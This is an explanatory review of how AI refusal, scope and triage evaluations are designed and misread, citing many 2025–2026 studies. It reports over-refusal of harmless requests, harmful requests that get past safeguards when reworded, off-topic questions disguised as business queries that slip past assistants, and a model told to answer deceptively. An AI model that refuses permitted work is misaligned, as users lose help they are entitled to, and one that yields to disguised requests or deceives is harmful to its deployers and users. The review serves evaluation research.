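*Beyond Over-Refusal* (Yuan, Nie and colleagues, 2025) extended XSTest's approach to 340 safe and 240 unsafe prompts. DeepSeek-R1 fully or partly refused 3.9% of the safe prompts and refused 81.3% of the unsafe ones. For Qwen2-VL, an older model built mainly for images, the figures were 27.4% and 90.9%. DeepSeek-R1 distinguished safe from unsafe prompts better, with a d′ of about 2.7 against 1.9 for Qwen2-VL, though Qwen2-VL looks safer on the unsafe prompts alone.

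The older over-refusal tests are now too easy for leading models. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) calls them "close to saturated" for six commercial models he ran in August 2026.

Over-refusal is also rare in everyday use. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives refusal rates on 100,000 real user prompts of 2.3% for the open-weight model Beam, 2.7% for Nemotron 3 Ultra and 4.3% for GPT-OSS-120B. Some of these prompts may deserve a refusal, so the ideal rate isn't zero. But Beam was less likely to help with harmless requests on topics related to harm, and this barely affects its overall rate because few everyday prompts come near the boundary.

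Models still differ enormously in specialist areas. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) tested 19 models on protein design, a normal part of drug research. They wrote 47 sets of three prompts, each set with the same task but with proteins from a low-risk, a medium-risk and a high-risk source. The benchmark also has a separate set of 15 prompts that any model should refuse.

Kimi K2.6 and Grok 4.20 both refused all 15 of those prompts on all five runs, so a tester who used only those prompts would rate them equal. On the main set, Kimi refused 94.9% of the time. Weidener and colleagues compare models by Youden's J, which is the refusal rate on high-risk prompts minus the refusal rate on low-risk ones. Grok had the highest J of any model, at 0.787. Kimi's J is at most about 0.15, because even if it refused every medium-risk and high-risk prompt, it must have refused at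 least 85% of the low-risk ones to reach 94.9% overall.

J measures only how closely Grok's refusals follow the three risk levels, so it does not show that Grok draws the boundary in the right place. The high-risk prompts in the main set describe legitimate research, and biologists and developers could reasonably disagree about which of them a model should refuse.

For the four Claude models, every refusal of the 15 prompts came from a content filter that Anthropic runs around the model. In Reynolds's terms, the test measured the whole arrangement of model and filter, so a developer who used the same model without the filter couldn't assume the same result.

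### The same harmful request in five wordings

These tests mostly give each request in a single wording. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, measured what a single wording misses. They took 370 harmful requests from two public collections and prepared four other versions of each, mostly by machine translation, so that every model received identical text. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was not among the models tested, judged whether each response contained usable harmful content. The researchers also reworded XSTest's 250 safe prompts the same way to check for new refusals.

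| Model | Harmful requests: unsafe in the standard wording | Harmful requests: unsafe in at least one of five wordings | Safe prompts: answered in the standard wording but refused in another |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5.4% | 12.4% | 6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.6% | 16.8% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.1% | 20.5% | 14% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.9% | 27.8% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.9% | 25.1% | 18% |

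Depending on the model, 5% to 13% of the 370 requests got a safe response in the standard wording and an unsafe one in another. Between 6% and 18% of the safe prompts went from an answer to a refusal. No rewording was consistently worse than the standard wording. Six of 20 comparisons with it showed a significant difference, and in most of those the rewording made the model safer. Different requests failed in different wordings, so the averages differed little between wordings. Average exam scores also changed little when researchers reworded the questions.

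To rule out chance, Zhou and colleagues also ran the standard wording five times on GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3. None of the 370 requests went from a safe response to an unsafe one on either model, compared with 9.2% and 6.2% when the wording changed. They ran everything at temperature 0, which removes most of the randomness from a model's choice of words. Chatbots usually run with more randomness, so rerunning the same wording on them would probably produce some unsafe responses too.

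The judge also found that the rewordings preserved the request's intent in 92–94% of cases for three of them and in 82% for the fourth. When the researchers kept only the cases where the intent was preserved, the share of requests with an unsafe response in at least one wording fell from 27.8% to 25.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and didn't change for GPT-4o-mini or DeepSeek-V3. Changes of intent therefore explain very little of the effect. However, the same judge rated both the intent and the responses, so misinterpreting a request could affect both ratings. One person checked its verdicts on 185 responses and mostly agreed.

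The result for safe prompts is weaker. Many of these prompts depend on a double meaning, as in "kill a Python process", and machine translation can easily lose the harmless sense. Some of the new refusals may therefore be reasonable responses to a garbled prompt. The researchers also didn't match the safe and harmful prompts by topic, so the two rates aren't strictly comparable. All five models date from 2024 or 2025, and the study covers only English and Chinese.

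Even so, the standard wording gave misleading results for all five models in both directions, much as the published insider-trading prompt did. A contrast pair in one wording has the same weakness, because a model can answer both halves correctly and still place the boundary elsewhere when the wording changes.

### The scope of a business assistant

Many policies have nothing to do with harm. A company that deploys an assistant to book medical appointments doesn't want it to do children's homework, though there is nothing dangerous about fractions. Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2026), in *OffTopicEval*, wrote scope rules for 21 such assistants and tested each of them with three kinds of question:

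- 50 questions within the assistant's scope
- 3,351 plain exam questions outside it
- the same exam questions rewritten to look like the assistant's normal business.

In one example, the appointment assistant refuses to convert a mixed number to a fraction, but does the conversion when the question presents the number as part of a compliance audit. The results in English for six of the models were:

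| Model | In-scope questions accepted | Plain out-of-scope questions refused | Disguised out-of-scope questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% |
| Mistral 24B | 73.1% | 99.9% | 76.4% |
| Qwen-3 235B | 99.1% | 99.3% | 28.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% |

Qwen-3 235B would pass almost any test made of in-scope questions and plain exam questions, since it accepts 99% of the in-scope questions and refuses 99% of the exam questions (d′ of about 4.8). But exam questions look nothing like requests for an appointment, so a model can separate the two by style without applying the scope rule. On the disguised questions, its d′ falls to about 1.8. It also refused fewer of the disguised questions in English (28.7%) than in Hindi (61.6%).

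Mistral 24B refused far more of the disguised questions than Qwen-3 235B, but it also refused more than a quarter of the legitimate ones. Its d′ on the disguised questions is about 1.3, so most of its apparent advantage comes from refusing more readily. Lei and colleagues rank it slightly above Qwen-3 235B because their overall score averages the acceptance and refusal rates, which doesn't separate skill at telling the two kinds of question apart from readiness to refuse.

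All the models date from 2024 or 2025, and the best of them already handled the disguised questions well. Some of the other models' errors may also be debatable. Lei and colleagues used a language model to check whether rewriting kept the underlying question the same, and found that it did in about 99% of cases. But a bank's assistant might reasonably help a customer with a sum that comes up in a question about a transaction. To test whether the assistant follows its rule, the bank must first decide whether such help is allowed.

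## Prompts that stand for a user's intent

A bank can clarify what its assistant is allowed to do by writing a better rule, but it can't settle what a customer wants that way. Suppose a passenger who wants a refund writes to an airline's assistant, "Your crew never turned up and I've missed my sister's wedding." Another passenger could send the same words hoping for an apology or a seat on the next flight. To serve the first passenger, the assistant has to recognise the message as a request for a refund and then start one.

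If the assistant replies only with sympathy, a tester can't tell whether it missed the request or recognised it and did nothing. If it sends the refund form, it may have worked out what the passenger wanted, or it may send the form to everyone who mentions a missing crew.

### Recognising an intent and acting on it

Let r be the probability that a model recognises the intent and a the probability that it replies well when it has. Let d be the probability that it replies well when it hasn't, for instance because its usual reply happens to suit. Then

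P(good reply) = r·a + (1 − r)·d.

With d = 0.5, two quite different assistants can get the same score:

| | Recognises the intent (r) | Replies well after recognising it (a) | Good replies | Bad replies that follow recognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant C | 60% | 100% | 80% | none |
| Assistant D | 100% | 80% | 80% | all |

The airline could improve Assistant C by having it ask passengers what they want. This wouldn't help Assistant D, which already recognises what they want but sometimes does something else. Assistant C gives a quarter of its good replies without recognising what the passenger wants.

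Averaging over different kinds of question hides the same difference. On the stories that Saxena and colleagues used, Llama 3.1 8B recognized what characters believed almost perfectly, predicted what they would do poorly, and scored 26.2% on judging their actions. Its overall score was 51.5%, which looks like guessing between two options. Adding worked examples to the prompt more than doubled the prediction score, to 66.0%, but lowered the judgment score to 14.0%, so a change that helps a model use a belief in one way can make it worse at using it in another.

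Models can also fail to recognize a user's intent. In *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, Sikes and Sreedharan (2026) imagine a banking chatbot that is asked to pay the rent and immediately empties the user's current account, when the user wanted to pay by credit card at the end of the month. They gave models planning problems in which a simulated user had stated only some of their goals, along with the plan the user had in mind. Qwen3.5-27B, generally the best model, found 75% of the unstated goals in its best type of problem and the exact set in 56% of those problems. In another type, it found 55% of the goals but the exact set in only 15% of problems.

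None of the models asked a clarifying question unless the researchers told them to. A plan can bring about things that the user doesn't care about, so in some problems a model may have been unable to identify the exact set of things the user does care about without asking.

### Asking for the intent, then for a reply

Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Recoverability-Controlled Safety Miscalibration in Large Language Models*, measured recognition and action separately with a benchmark called RiskCueBench. It has 120 high-risk intents, in categories such as sabotage and privacy intrusion, and 40 control intents. Each high-risk intent is worded four ways: as an abstract request, with concrete context added, with an explicit mention of the risk added, and with both additions. Including the prompts for the controls, the benchmark has 640 prompts.

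The researchers gave each prompt twice to each of 25 models. The first time, the model had to state the requested action, its object, its goal, the context and the form of answer wanted. This description was scored from 0 to 4, with 3 for getting the action, object and goal right and 4 for also getting the context right. The second time, the model replied to the prompt. Language models then labelled whether the reply was a refusal and whether it advanced the harmful goal, and gave it a safety score from 0 (unsafe cooperation) to 4 (a refusal with a safe alternative).

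The main comparison is between the abstract wording and the wording with concrete context. It includes only pairs in which the model scored at least 3 for recognition on both. The table shows how the replies changed when the researchers added context.

| Pairs compared | Number of pairs | Refusal rate | Unsafe cooperation | Safety score (0–4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3,000 | −0.164 | +0.102 | −0.420 |
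| Intent recognised in both wordings | 2,335 | −0.175 | +0.107 | −0.440 |
| Intent missed in at least one wording | 665 | −0.126 | +0.083 | −0.347 |
| Recognition score of 4 in both wordings | 766 | −0.064 | +0.037 | −0.217 |

Adding context reduced refusals by 17.5 percentage points in the pairs where models recognised the intent both times, slightly more than it did overall. Failure to recognise the intent therefore can't explain most of the drop in refusals.

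Among the pairs with a perfect recognition score, the safety score fell half as much, by 0.217, and none of the three changes was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple tests. The 95% interval for the change in safety score runs from −0.688 to −0.013, so the data are compatible with the full effect and with almost none. Models that grasp the whole request may be less easily swayed by context, or the models with perfect scores may also have had better safety training. The study therefore shows that replies can change after a model has identified the action, object and goal, but it does not establish whether they still change when the model has identified everything.

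The safety score itself is not very reliable. Wang and colleagues had two people label 400 records, with a third settling disagreements, and compared the results with the benchmark's labels using Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The benchmark's safety score matched the human score in 40.4% of cases, when chance would give about 19%, so kappa was 0.266. Kappa was 0.567 for refusals and 0.743 for whether the model had recognised the intent. The sample deliberately included many borderline cases, so agreement is probably better on the full set.

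Random labelling errors would not favour either wording, but a systematic bias could. The added context also made replies 22 words longer on average and more focused on the task. If the labelling models tend to rate such replies as less safe, that bias could account for part of the 0.440 drop. There is stronger evidence for the fall in refusals, because it also appears in measures that don't use the labelling models. The share of replies that opened with a stock refusal phrase fell by 20.5 percentage points over all 3,000 pairs, and a keyword search for refusals found a drop of 7.4 points.

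The averages also don't represent most of the models. The safety score fell by 2.30 for Gemma and by at least 1 for the Baichuan, Falcon and Phi models, which are all small. It barely changed for the DeepSeek, GLM and GPT-OSS families. The study included no closed model from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, so it provides little evidence about the chatbots most people use.

A more serious doubt concerns what the prompts ask for. To make the benchmark safe to publish, Wang and colleagues wrote the high-risk prompts as abstract requests for an assessment, such as whether a request for restricted records "should be treated as risky". Helping with such an assessment seems legitimate, so a model that switches from refusing to assessing may have improved. The added context could also include a role, a constraint or an answer format. A system administrator who asks the model to classify a request may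 want something different from a stranger who asks about the same request in the abstract. In that case the user's intent changed along with the wording, and a different reply was appropriate.

RiskCueBench also measures recognition in a separate conversation. Asking a model what the user wants may prompt an analysis that the model doesn't do when it simply replies. Researchers have to look at the model's internal activity to find out what it has recognized by the time it replies.

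### Reading an intent with a linear probe

Each layer of a language model turns the text so far into long lists of numbers called activations. A linear probe multiplies each number in one list by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. If h is the list, w the weights and b a constant, then

P(the user has this intent | h) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b)).

Researchers fit w and b to messages whose intent they know and then test the probe on other messages. The model being studied doesn't change.

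In *They Infer What You Meant*, Kwon (2026) applied this to people who share something they have made and want either appreciation or criticism. His main experiment used the small model Qwen2.5-3B and 120 messages about 60 objects, with one message of each kind per object. In one message about a birdhouse, the sender mentions being proud of it, and in the other, the sender asks for blunt criticism. Both messages end with "Okay, here it is: the birdhouse. It works now." The probe reads the activations at the end of the message, just before the model starts its reply. At layer 24 of 36, it identified the intent 100% of the time.

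A probe with thousands of inputs can easily pick up something other than the intent, so Kwon added several controls:

- The two messages in a pair end identically, so the last words can't give the intent away.
- Each intent has eight phrasings, and Kwon always tested the probe on phrasings that it hadn't seen in training.
- A classifier that sees only which words a message contains scored 48% on the same test, which is no better than guessing.
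- Probes trained on randomly shuffled labels never scored above 61%.
- When both kinds of sender made an explicit request, one for praise and one for criticism, probes still scored 90–100% across four models, compared with 69% for the word-based classifier.

In all these messages the sender says what they want, so the intent is part of the sentence's literal meaning. Kwon also wrote messages that only imply it. For example, a sender who mentions a birthday present for their mother wants appreciation, and one who mentions a piece for a portfolio wants criticism. Probes scored 87–95% on these messages in six models, against 65% for the word-based classifier. But presents are also a warmer subject than portfolios. When Kwon trained a probe on warm messages and tested it on neutral ones, it scored 83% in Qwen2.5-3B and only 63% in Llama 3.1 8B. Much of what the probe detects in Llama therefore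 seems to depend on the setting as well as the intent.

### What happened when the intent was readable

When senders wanted appreciation, Qwen2.5-3B replied suitably only 65% of the time and otherwise gave feedback they hadn't asked for. Three of the six models had this problem, replying suitably in 57–65% of cases, while the other three did so in 82–93%. Probes identified the stated intent perfectly in all six, so probe accuracy didn't predict which models would act on that intent.

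An explicit instruction about what the sender wanted raised Qwen2.5-3B's rate to 93%. A vague instruction to consider what the person was looking for lowered the rate to 45%, apparently because it prompted the model to help more.

Kwon also tried to change the replies by steering, which means adding a vector to the model's activations while it writes. The vector pointed in the direction the probe used to detect wanting appreciation. At layer 30, adding it at half strength raised the share of suitable replies from 65% to 82%, and full strength raised it to 98%. At layer 24, where the probe made no errors, steering had almost no effect (67%). Kwon infers that the model represents the intent several layers before the intent affects the reply. He notes that the same order may be common for information that does affect a model's replies, since he ran no comparison with such a case.

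The 98% is less impressive given the results for senders who wanted criticism. In the two Qwen models that Kwon steered this way, the share of these senders who received feedback fell from 77% to 7% in one and from 80% to 12% in the other. If half of all senders want appreciation and half want criticism, steering lowers Qwen2.5-3B's share of suitable replies from just over 70% to just over 50%. The steered model gives nearly everyone appreciation, like the refund assistant that says yes to everybody.

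Kwon argues that the vector does more than switch feedback off, because it is nearly perpendicular to the direction that separates replies with feedback from those without. But a vector can suppress feedback without lining up with that direction. Kwon also compared the probe's vector with 48 random ones by steering 24 messages towards criticism and then towards appreciation, and counting how many more replies offered feedback in the first case. The difference was 14 with the probe's vector and 13 with the most effective random vector. For another pair of intents, wanting support and wanting help, random vectors worked about as well as the learned one.

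The experiment is good evidence that a model can fail to act on an intent even when a probe decodes it perfectly. It is much weaker evidence that steering makes the model act on that intent, because a model that did so would still criticise the birdhouse when the sender asks for criticism.

### Why readable information may go unused

Activations preserve much of the text a model has processed, but the rest of the model may use only some of it. *Use and usability* (2026), which compares ideas of representation across several sciences, makes the general point that information in one part of a system plays no role in behaviour if it never reaches the parts that produce the behaviour. A complicated probe might even compute the user's intent on its own from the traces of the text. Researchers reduce this risk by using simple probes and checking that these probes can't also learn random labels.

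In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), when the model gave a wrong answer, a probe read the correct one from the final layer 73.9% of the time, 37 times the rate expected from chance.

Probes can also miss information that matters. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports both errors in vision models that count objects. In the final layer, probes could read the count from the activations for the objects, but replacing those activations didn't change the model's answer. In the middle layers, replacing them did change the answer, though probes could read little about the count there.

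Researchers therefore have to intervene on the activations to test whether a model uses some information. They can remove the information, replace it with activations from another prompt, or add a vector to the activations, as Kwon did. Adding a vector shows that the output can respond to it. Removing information is a better test of whether the model normally depends on it.

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe that detects whether a statement is true. They told Gemma 2 9B to answer deceptively when judging statements as true or false. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into thousands of simpler features, to find the features that the probe weighted most heavily and those whose removal most affected the model's answer. Only about 12% of the top features were on both lists.

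Removing features on both lists changed 13–27% of the answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that only the probe weighted heavily changed about 6%, and removing random ones changed about 1%. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time, so the removals hadn't simply broken it. When the researchers chose the features using half of the statements and tested them on the other half, the gap between the first two groups narrowed to 12.2% versus 8.5%. So a probe's weights are a poor guide to what the model uses, though removing the features that only the probe weighted heavily still had some effect.

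In one test, 86 of the 90 changed answers went from "True" to "False", whether or not the statement was true. As with Kwon's steering, the intervention pushed the model towards one answer without making its answers more accurate.

### Standards for representing an intent

Philosophers have proposed standards for when such evidence justifies saying that a model represents something. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, gives three criteria and a test for each:

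- Information: the activations carry information about the property, which a successful probe can show.
- Use: the model uses that information for its task, so removing it makes the output worse.
- Misrepresentation: the activations can be wrong about the property, and correcting them makes the output better.

Removal has to satisfy two conditions. If g is a probe for the intent, h the activations and a(h) the activations after the intervention, then the probe's uncertainty, measured as entropy H, must rise:

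H(g(a(h))) > H(g(h)).

This must hold for every successful probe that could plausibly resemble the way the rest of the model reads the information. Otherwise the model might still read it in another way. Probes for other properties must also give roughly the same results as before, because the same activations may carry the message's topic or tone, and damaging those could also change the reply. Nobody can check every probe and every property, so Harding treats representation as a matter of degree.

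She illustrates misrepresentation with a model that calls "John danced waltzes across the room" ungrammatical, possibly because it treats "waltzes" as a verb. A researcher can test this explanation by shifting the activations towards "noun" and checking whether the model becomes more likely to accept the sentence. *Representation in large language models* keeps conditions close to the first two criteria but drops the third, and prefers an account that isn't tied to a particular task.

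*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four standards for beliefs, which a model can meet to varying degrees. Two of them, accuracy and use, largely match Harding's first two criteria. Coherence requires the reading to stay the same when a sentence is rephrased and to reverse when it is negated. Uniformity requires the same method of reading to work across different subjects. Herrmann and Levinstein had earlier found that some probes for truth fell from over 80% accuracy to 40–60% when the test included sentences with "not", so accuracy on one set of sentences wasn't enough.

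These standards carry over to intent fairly well. Kwon's results meet some of them better than others:

| Standard | What it requires for an intent | Kwon's results |
|---|---|---|
| Information or accuracy | A probe identifies the intent in new messages | 100% when the sender states it, 87–95% when the sender hints |
| Coherence | The reading survives rephrasing | 100% on phrasings the probe hadn't seen |
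| Uniformity | One probe works across kinds of message | 100% on 23 handwritten messages, but 63–83% from warm messages to neutral ones |
| Use | Removing the information makes replies fit the intent less well | Kwon added a vector but did not remove the information |
| Misrepresentation | Correcting a wrong reading improves the reply | The probe's readings of stated intents were already right |

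In the last row, the activations correctly represented what the sender wanted, so the unwanted feedback must come from how the rest of the model handles that information. If the activations had been wrong, correcting them could have fixed the reply.

Use is the hardest standard to apply. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that an honest model and a deceptive one could use the same belief to produce opposite outputs. Similarly, a model should refuse if it recognises that a user wants to break into an account, but help if it recognises that the user wants to recover their own. Before removing this information, a researcher has to decide which replies would count as worse, which requires knowing the correct reply.

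Models can also behave equally safely on every test of their outputs and still differ in how robust that safety is internally. *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails* (Jiang, Gjølbye and colleagues, 2026) showed this for a few deliberately constructed models.

An airline that rents a closed model can't run these internal tests because it has no access to the model's activations. It can still ask the assistant in one conversation what the passenger who missed the wedding wants, and collect the assistant's normal reply in another. It will have to ask the passenger whether either answer is right.

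## Prompts that stand for a risk condition

Unlike a passenger, who can confirm what they meant, a patient with a tight chest usually can't say whether they are in danger. Testers of health chatbots therefore use triage, the sorting of patients by how urgently they need care. They write a short case, called a vignette, and physicians agree on how soon such a patient should be seen. The target is the patient's danger, which nobody can check against a later outcome because the patient is fictional.

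Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, tested ChatGPT Health, a consumer service that OpenAI launched in January 2026. They wrote 30 scenarios in two versions each, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as laboratory results and vital signs. They then made 16 variants of each of these 60 vignettes by changing four details: the patient's race, the patient's gender, whether friends or family had played down the symptoms, and whether something made it hard to reach care. Every prompt demanded one letter:

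- A: stay at home and watch for changes
- B: make an appointment for some time in the coming weeks
- C: see a doctor within 24–48 hours
- D: leave for the emergency department immediately.

### The crisis banner

ChatGPT Health can show a "Help is available" banner with a link to a US suicide and crisis line. In one scenario, the patient has suicidal thoughts and has identified a method. The banner appeared in all 16 variants without laboratory results and in none of the 16 with them. The results were normal, which doesn't make such a patient any safer, so adding them changed the prompt's wording but not the risk it stood for.

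An evaluator who saw only the version without results would have concluded that the banner reliably reaches patients at this level of risk. Sixteen successes in 16 runs seem to put a 95% upper confidence limit of 17% on the failure rate. Seeing only the other version would have led the evaluator to conclude that the banner never reaches these patients.

The 16 runs agreed because they shared nearly all their text. They are evidence that the banner doesn't depend on the four details varied in this scenario, but they count as roughly one prompt for any other change in wording. The 17% limit therefore doesn't cover patients who paste in a blood test. A reviewer in the published *Peer Review File* (2026) made the same point about the whole study, that 960 prompts are not 960 separate tests if the variations don't affect the output.

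A missing banner also doesn't prove that the model failed to detect the danger. The platform adds the banner below the model's reply, and the triage recommendations were the same with and without laboratory results. Someone who graded only the letters would have overlooked the problem with the banner.

Ramaswamy and colleagues at first reported that laboratory results suppressed the banner. When a reviewer pointed out that this rested on one vignette, they added five scenarios. The full results cover seven:

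| Scenario | Thoughts of suicide | Method identified | Banner with results | Banner without results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identified method | active | yes | 0/16 | 16/16 |
| Sleep-deprived new parent | active | yes | 0/16 | 0/16 |
| First-ever thoughts under acute stress | active | yes | 0/16 | 0/16 |
| After job loss | active | no | 0/16 | 0/16 |
| After antidepressant failure | active | no | 16/16 | 7/16 |
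| Involving alcohol | active | no | 0/16 | 0/16 |
| Worsening depression | passive | no | 2/16 | 0/16 |

Laboratory results don't consistently suppress the banner. After antidepressant failure, adding laboratory results made the banner appear more often. The banner also doesn't follow severity, since it never appeared for two of the three patients who had identified a method.

According to the paper's abstract, the banner also appeared more often when patients described no specific method. The difference is small, at 25 of 128 runs without a method (19.5%) and 16 of 96 with one (16.7%), and nearly all the banners in each group came from a single scenario. With laboratory results, the banner appeared in 18 of 64 runs without a method and 0 of 48 with one. Without laboratory results, the direction reversed, to 7 of 64 and 16 of 48. Seven scenarios are enough to show that the banner is unreliable,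 but too few to show that it appears more often in less severe cases.

### Two conditions behind the headline rate

The study's best-known finding is that ChatGPT Health under-triaged 51.6% of emergencies, recommending less urgent care than the patient needed. That is 33 of 64 responses, all about either a worsening asthma attack or diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood.

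| Emergency | Under-triaged with results | Under-triaged with symptoms only |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | 13/16 | 15/16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 5/16 | 0/16 |
| Stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and aortic dissection | 0/64 | 0/64 |

If the 64 responses were independent, the standard error of the 51.6% would be about 6 percentage points. But the rates for the two conditions are 87.5% and 15.6%, and treating them as a sample of two gives a standard error of 36 points. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested the four classic emergencies later, after a reviewer worried about the small number of cases. Including them lowers the overall rate to 33 of 192, or 17%. Neither 51.6% nor 17% is an estimate of how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies in general, because both depend on which conditions the researchers chose.

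Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT Health recognises unmistakable emergencies but misses those where the danger lies in how the illness is likely to progress. The model's explanations fit this suggestion. In the asthma case, it treated the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring. In some replies about ketoacidosis, it named the condition but still recommended seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours. That resembles the gap between recognising an intent and acting on it. But asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors, so their suggestion needs testing on many more conditions.

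ChatGPT Health also chose too urgent a level in 64.8% of responses about patients who could safely stay at home, so it did not generally understate urgency. An OpenAI spokesperson told Pulse, a British publication for health professionals, that the study did not reflect how people typically use the service.

### Choosing a letter or answering in prose

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* that the test's format produced part of the error. The model had to answer with a letter, use only the information in the message, and choose even if it would normally ask a question. In their first study, they wrote their own asthma case and ran it 25 times in each of two formats. The table shows how often each model recommended emergency care.

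| Model | Forced to choose a letter | Free text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 16% | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 24% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 100% |

Both formats had the same medical content. An evaluator who saw only the letter answers would have concluded that Gemini 3.1 Pro never recognises this emergency, though it recommended emergency care every time it answered in its own words.

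The effect doesn't carry over even to another asthma case. On the symptom-only asthma prompt from the original study, GPT-5.2 chose the emergency letter in all 16 variants. Without the format instructions, its prose received a less urgent rating on both tries. Claude Opus 4.6, which format had not affected, responded to reassurance from friends or family. On the original ketoacidosis prompt, it recommended emergency care in all eight variants without such a remark and in only one of the eight with it. The 16 variants therefore revealed something about Claude, though they were mostly redundant for the banner.

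For a more faithful replication, the researchers ran the original 60 vignettes through six models, using only the variant with a white man, no reassuring remark and no barrier to care. They also had a language model rewrite each vignette as a patient might put it. A physician checked the rewrites, and the researchers replaced eight that had changed the content or urgency.

| Message | Answer | Acceptable answers, all 60 vignettes | Under-triage, four emergency vignettes |
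|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | letter, explanation and confidence score | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original wording without format instructions | free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient-style rewrite | free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient-style rewrite | letter only | 84.4% | 20.8% |

Free text with patient-style messages scored slightly lower than the original format, the opposite of the first study's result, so the researchers dropped an earlier claim that natural interaction rescues triage. The 50.0% comes from different models answering in a different format, so its closeness to the original 51.6% does not confirm that figure.

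### How a four-point scale creates errors

To score the free text, two language models converted each reply to a letter. They had instructions to score the main recommendation and ignore advice about what to do if things changed. A typical reply to the symptom-only ketoacidosis case told the patient to check their glucose and ketones now and be seen the same day. It added that they should go to the emergency department if the levels were high or they couldn't check. The advice is roughly

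- emergency department now, if the ketones are high or unknown
- a doctor today, otherwise.

A patient with ketoacidosis who follows this advice correctly goes to the emergency department whether or not they have a meter. But the scale has no letter for "today", and a single letter can't express the condition in the advice, so the scoring removed the part that depended on the patient's actual danger. The scoring models often gave a C, which counts as a missed emergency, and all 48 of the ratings that made up the 50.0% were C.

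A keyword search suggested that 60% of the replies to patient-style messages recommended more urgent care only if some condition was met, and that 37% asked the patient a question. A single message and reply can't show how the advice would have changed after the patient answered.

This doesn't show how much of the 50.0% is scoring error. The models produced the prose and the letters in separate runs, and the letter-only runs contained no explanation, though the paper at one point treats the two as the same advice. A model may actually recommend less urgent care when it writes prose. The researchers acknowledge elsewhere that they can't separate the two effects.

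The correct answer for the asthma cases is also disputed. The three physicians in the original study agreed closely on the labels (Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement among several raters, was 0.90), but they worked from the same guidelines. A physician who audited the replication disagreed that the asthma patient had to go to the emergency department immediately. The objection is stronger for the symptom-only version, which omits measurements such as a raised carbon dioxide level but keeps the emergency label.

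However, format and labels don't fully explain ChatGPT Health's results. With the original prompt, the six models in the replication chose the emergency department in all 12 runs of the asthma case that produced results. ChatGPT Health failed to choose it in 13 of its 16 variants. Even allowing for the changed details, that looks like a weakness of the product OpenAI was running at the time.

### Medical features at the answer token

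To find where the format takes effect, Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues looked inside three small open models as they read the same 60 cases (*Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, 2026). They used a sparse autoencoder to find features that respond to medical text. These features were active while the model read the case, whether or not the prompt asked for a letter, but were inactive in every case at the last token before the model chose its letter.

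The researchers also trained probes to detect whether a case was an emergency. They measured success by AUC, the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen emergency above a randomly chosen non-emergency. An AUC of 0.5 is chance.

| Model | AUC on the case text | AUC just before the letter | AUC just before a free-text reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
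| Qwen3-8B | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.49 |

The paper favours the view that the format mainly affects how a model turns its reading of the case into an answer. The similar activity on the case text is weak support for this, because these models process text from left to right, so format instructions placed after the case could not have changed how they processed it. The loss of urgency information before the answer was also about as large in free text, so it can't by itself explain why the formats gave different results.

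A failed probe also doesn't show that the information is gone. Qwen still chose an acceptable letter for about three-quarters of the cases, so it must have used some information about urgency that the probe missed. The medical features distinguish medical from non-medical text and don't measure urgency, so it is less surprising that they were inactive. Intervening on features linked to the format in Gemma 3 4B changed at most two of its 60 answers.

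Gemma 3 4B gave acceptable answers to 55.0% of cases when it answered with letters and 71.7% when it answered in free text. A simpler experiment explained most of this gap. When the researchers shuffled which letter stood for which recommendation, the model's average score with letters rose to 69.8%. The original answer key had somehow steered it towards B in cases where C was correct. Gemma 3 12B did better with letters (81.7%) than in free text (71.7%), and shuffling didn't remove that gap.

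### Psychiatric emergencies

A chatbot can avoid missing emergencies by sending everyone to the emergency department. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* notes that half of its 50 vignettes required immediate emergency care, so a model that always recommended it would score 50%. Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026), in *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, made this strategy easier to detect. They chose 28 combinations of a psychiatric problem and a risk, such as psychosis and self-harm, and used a language model to write four cases for each, one at each level of urgency. The cases for each combination resemble contrast pairs, though they differ by more than a small edit.

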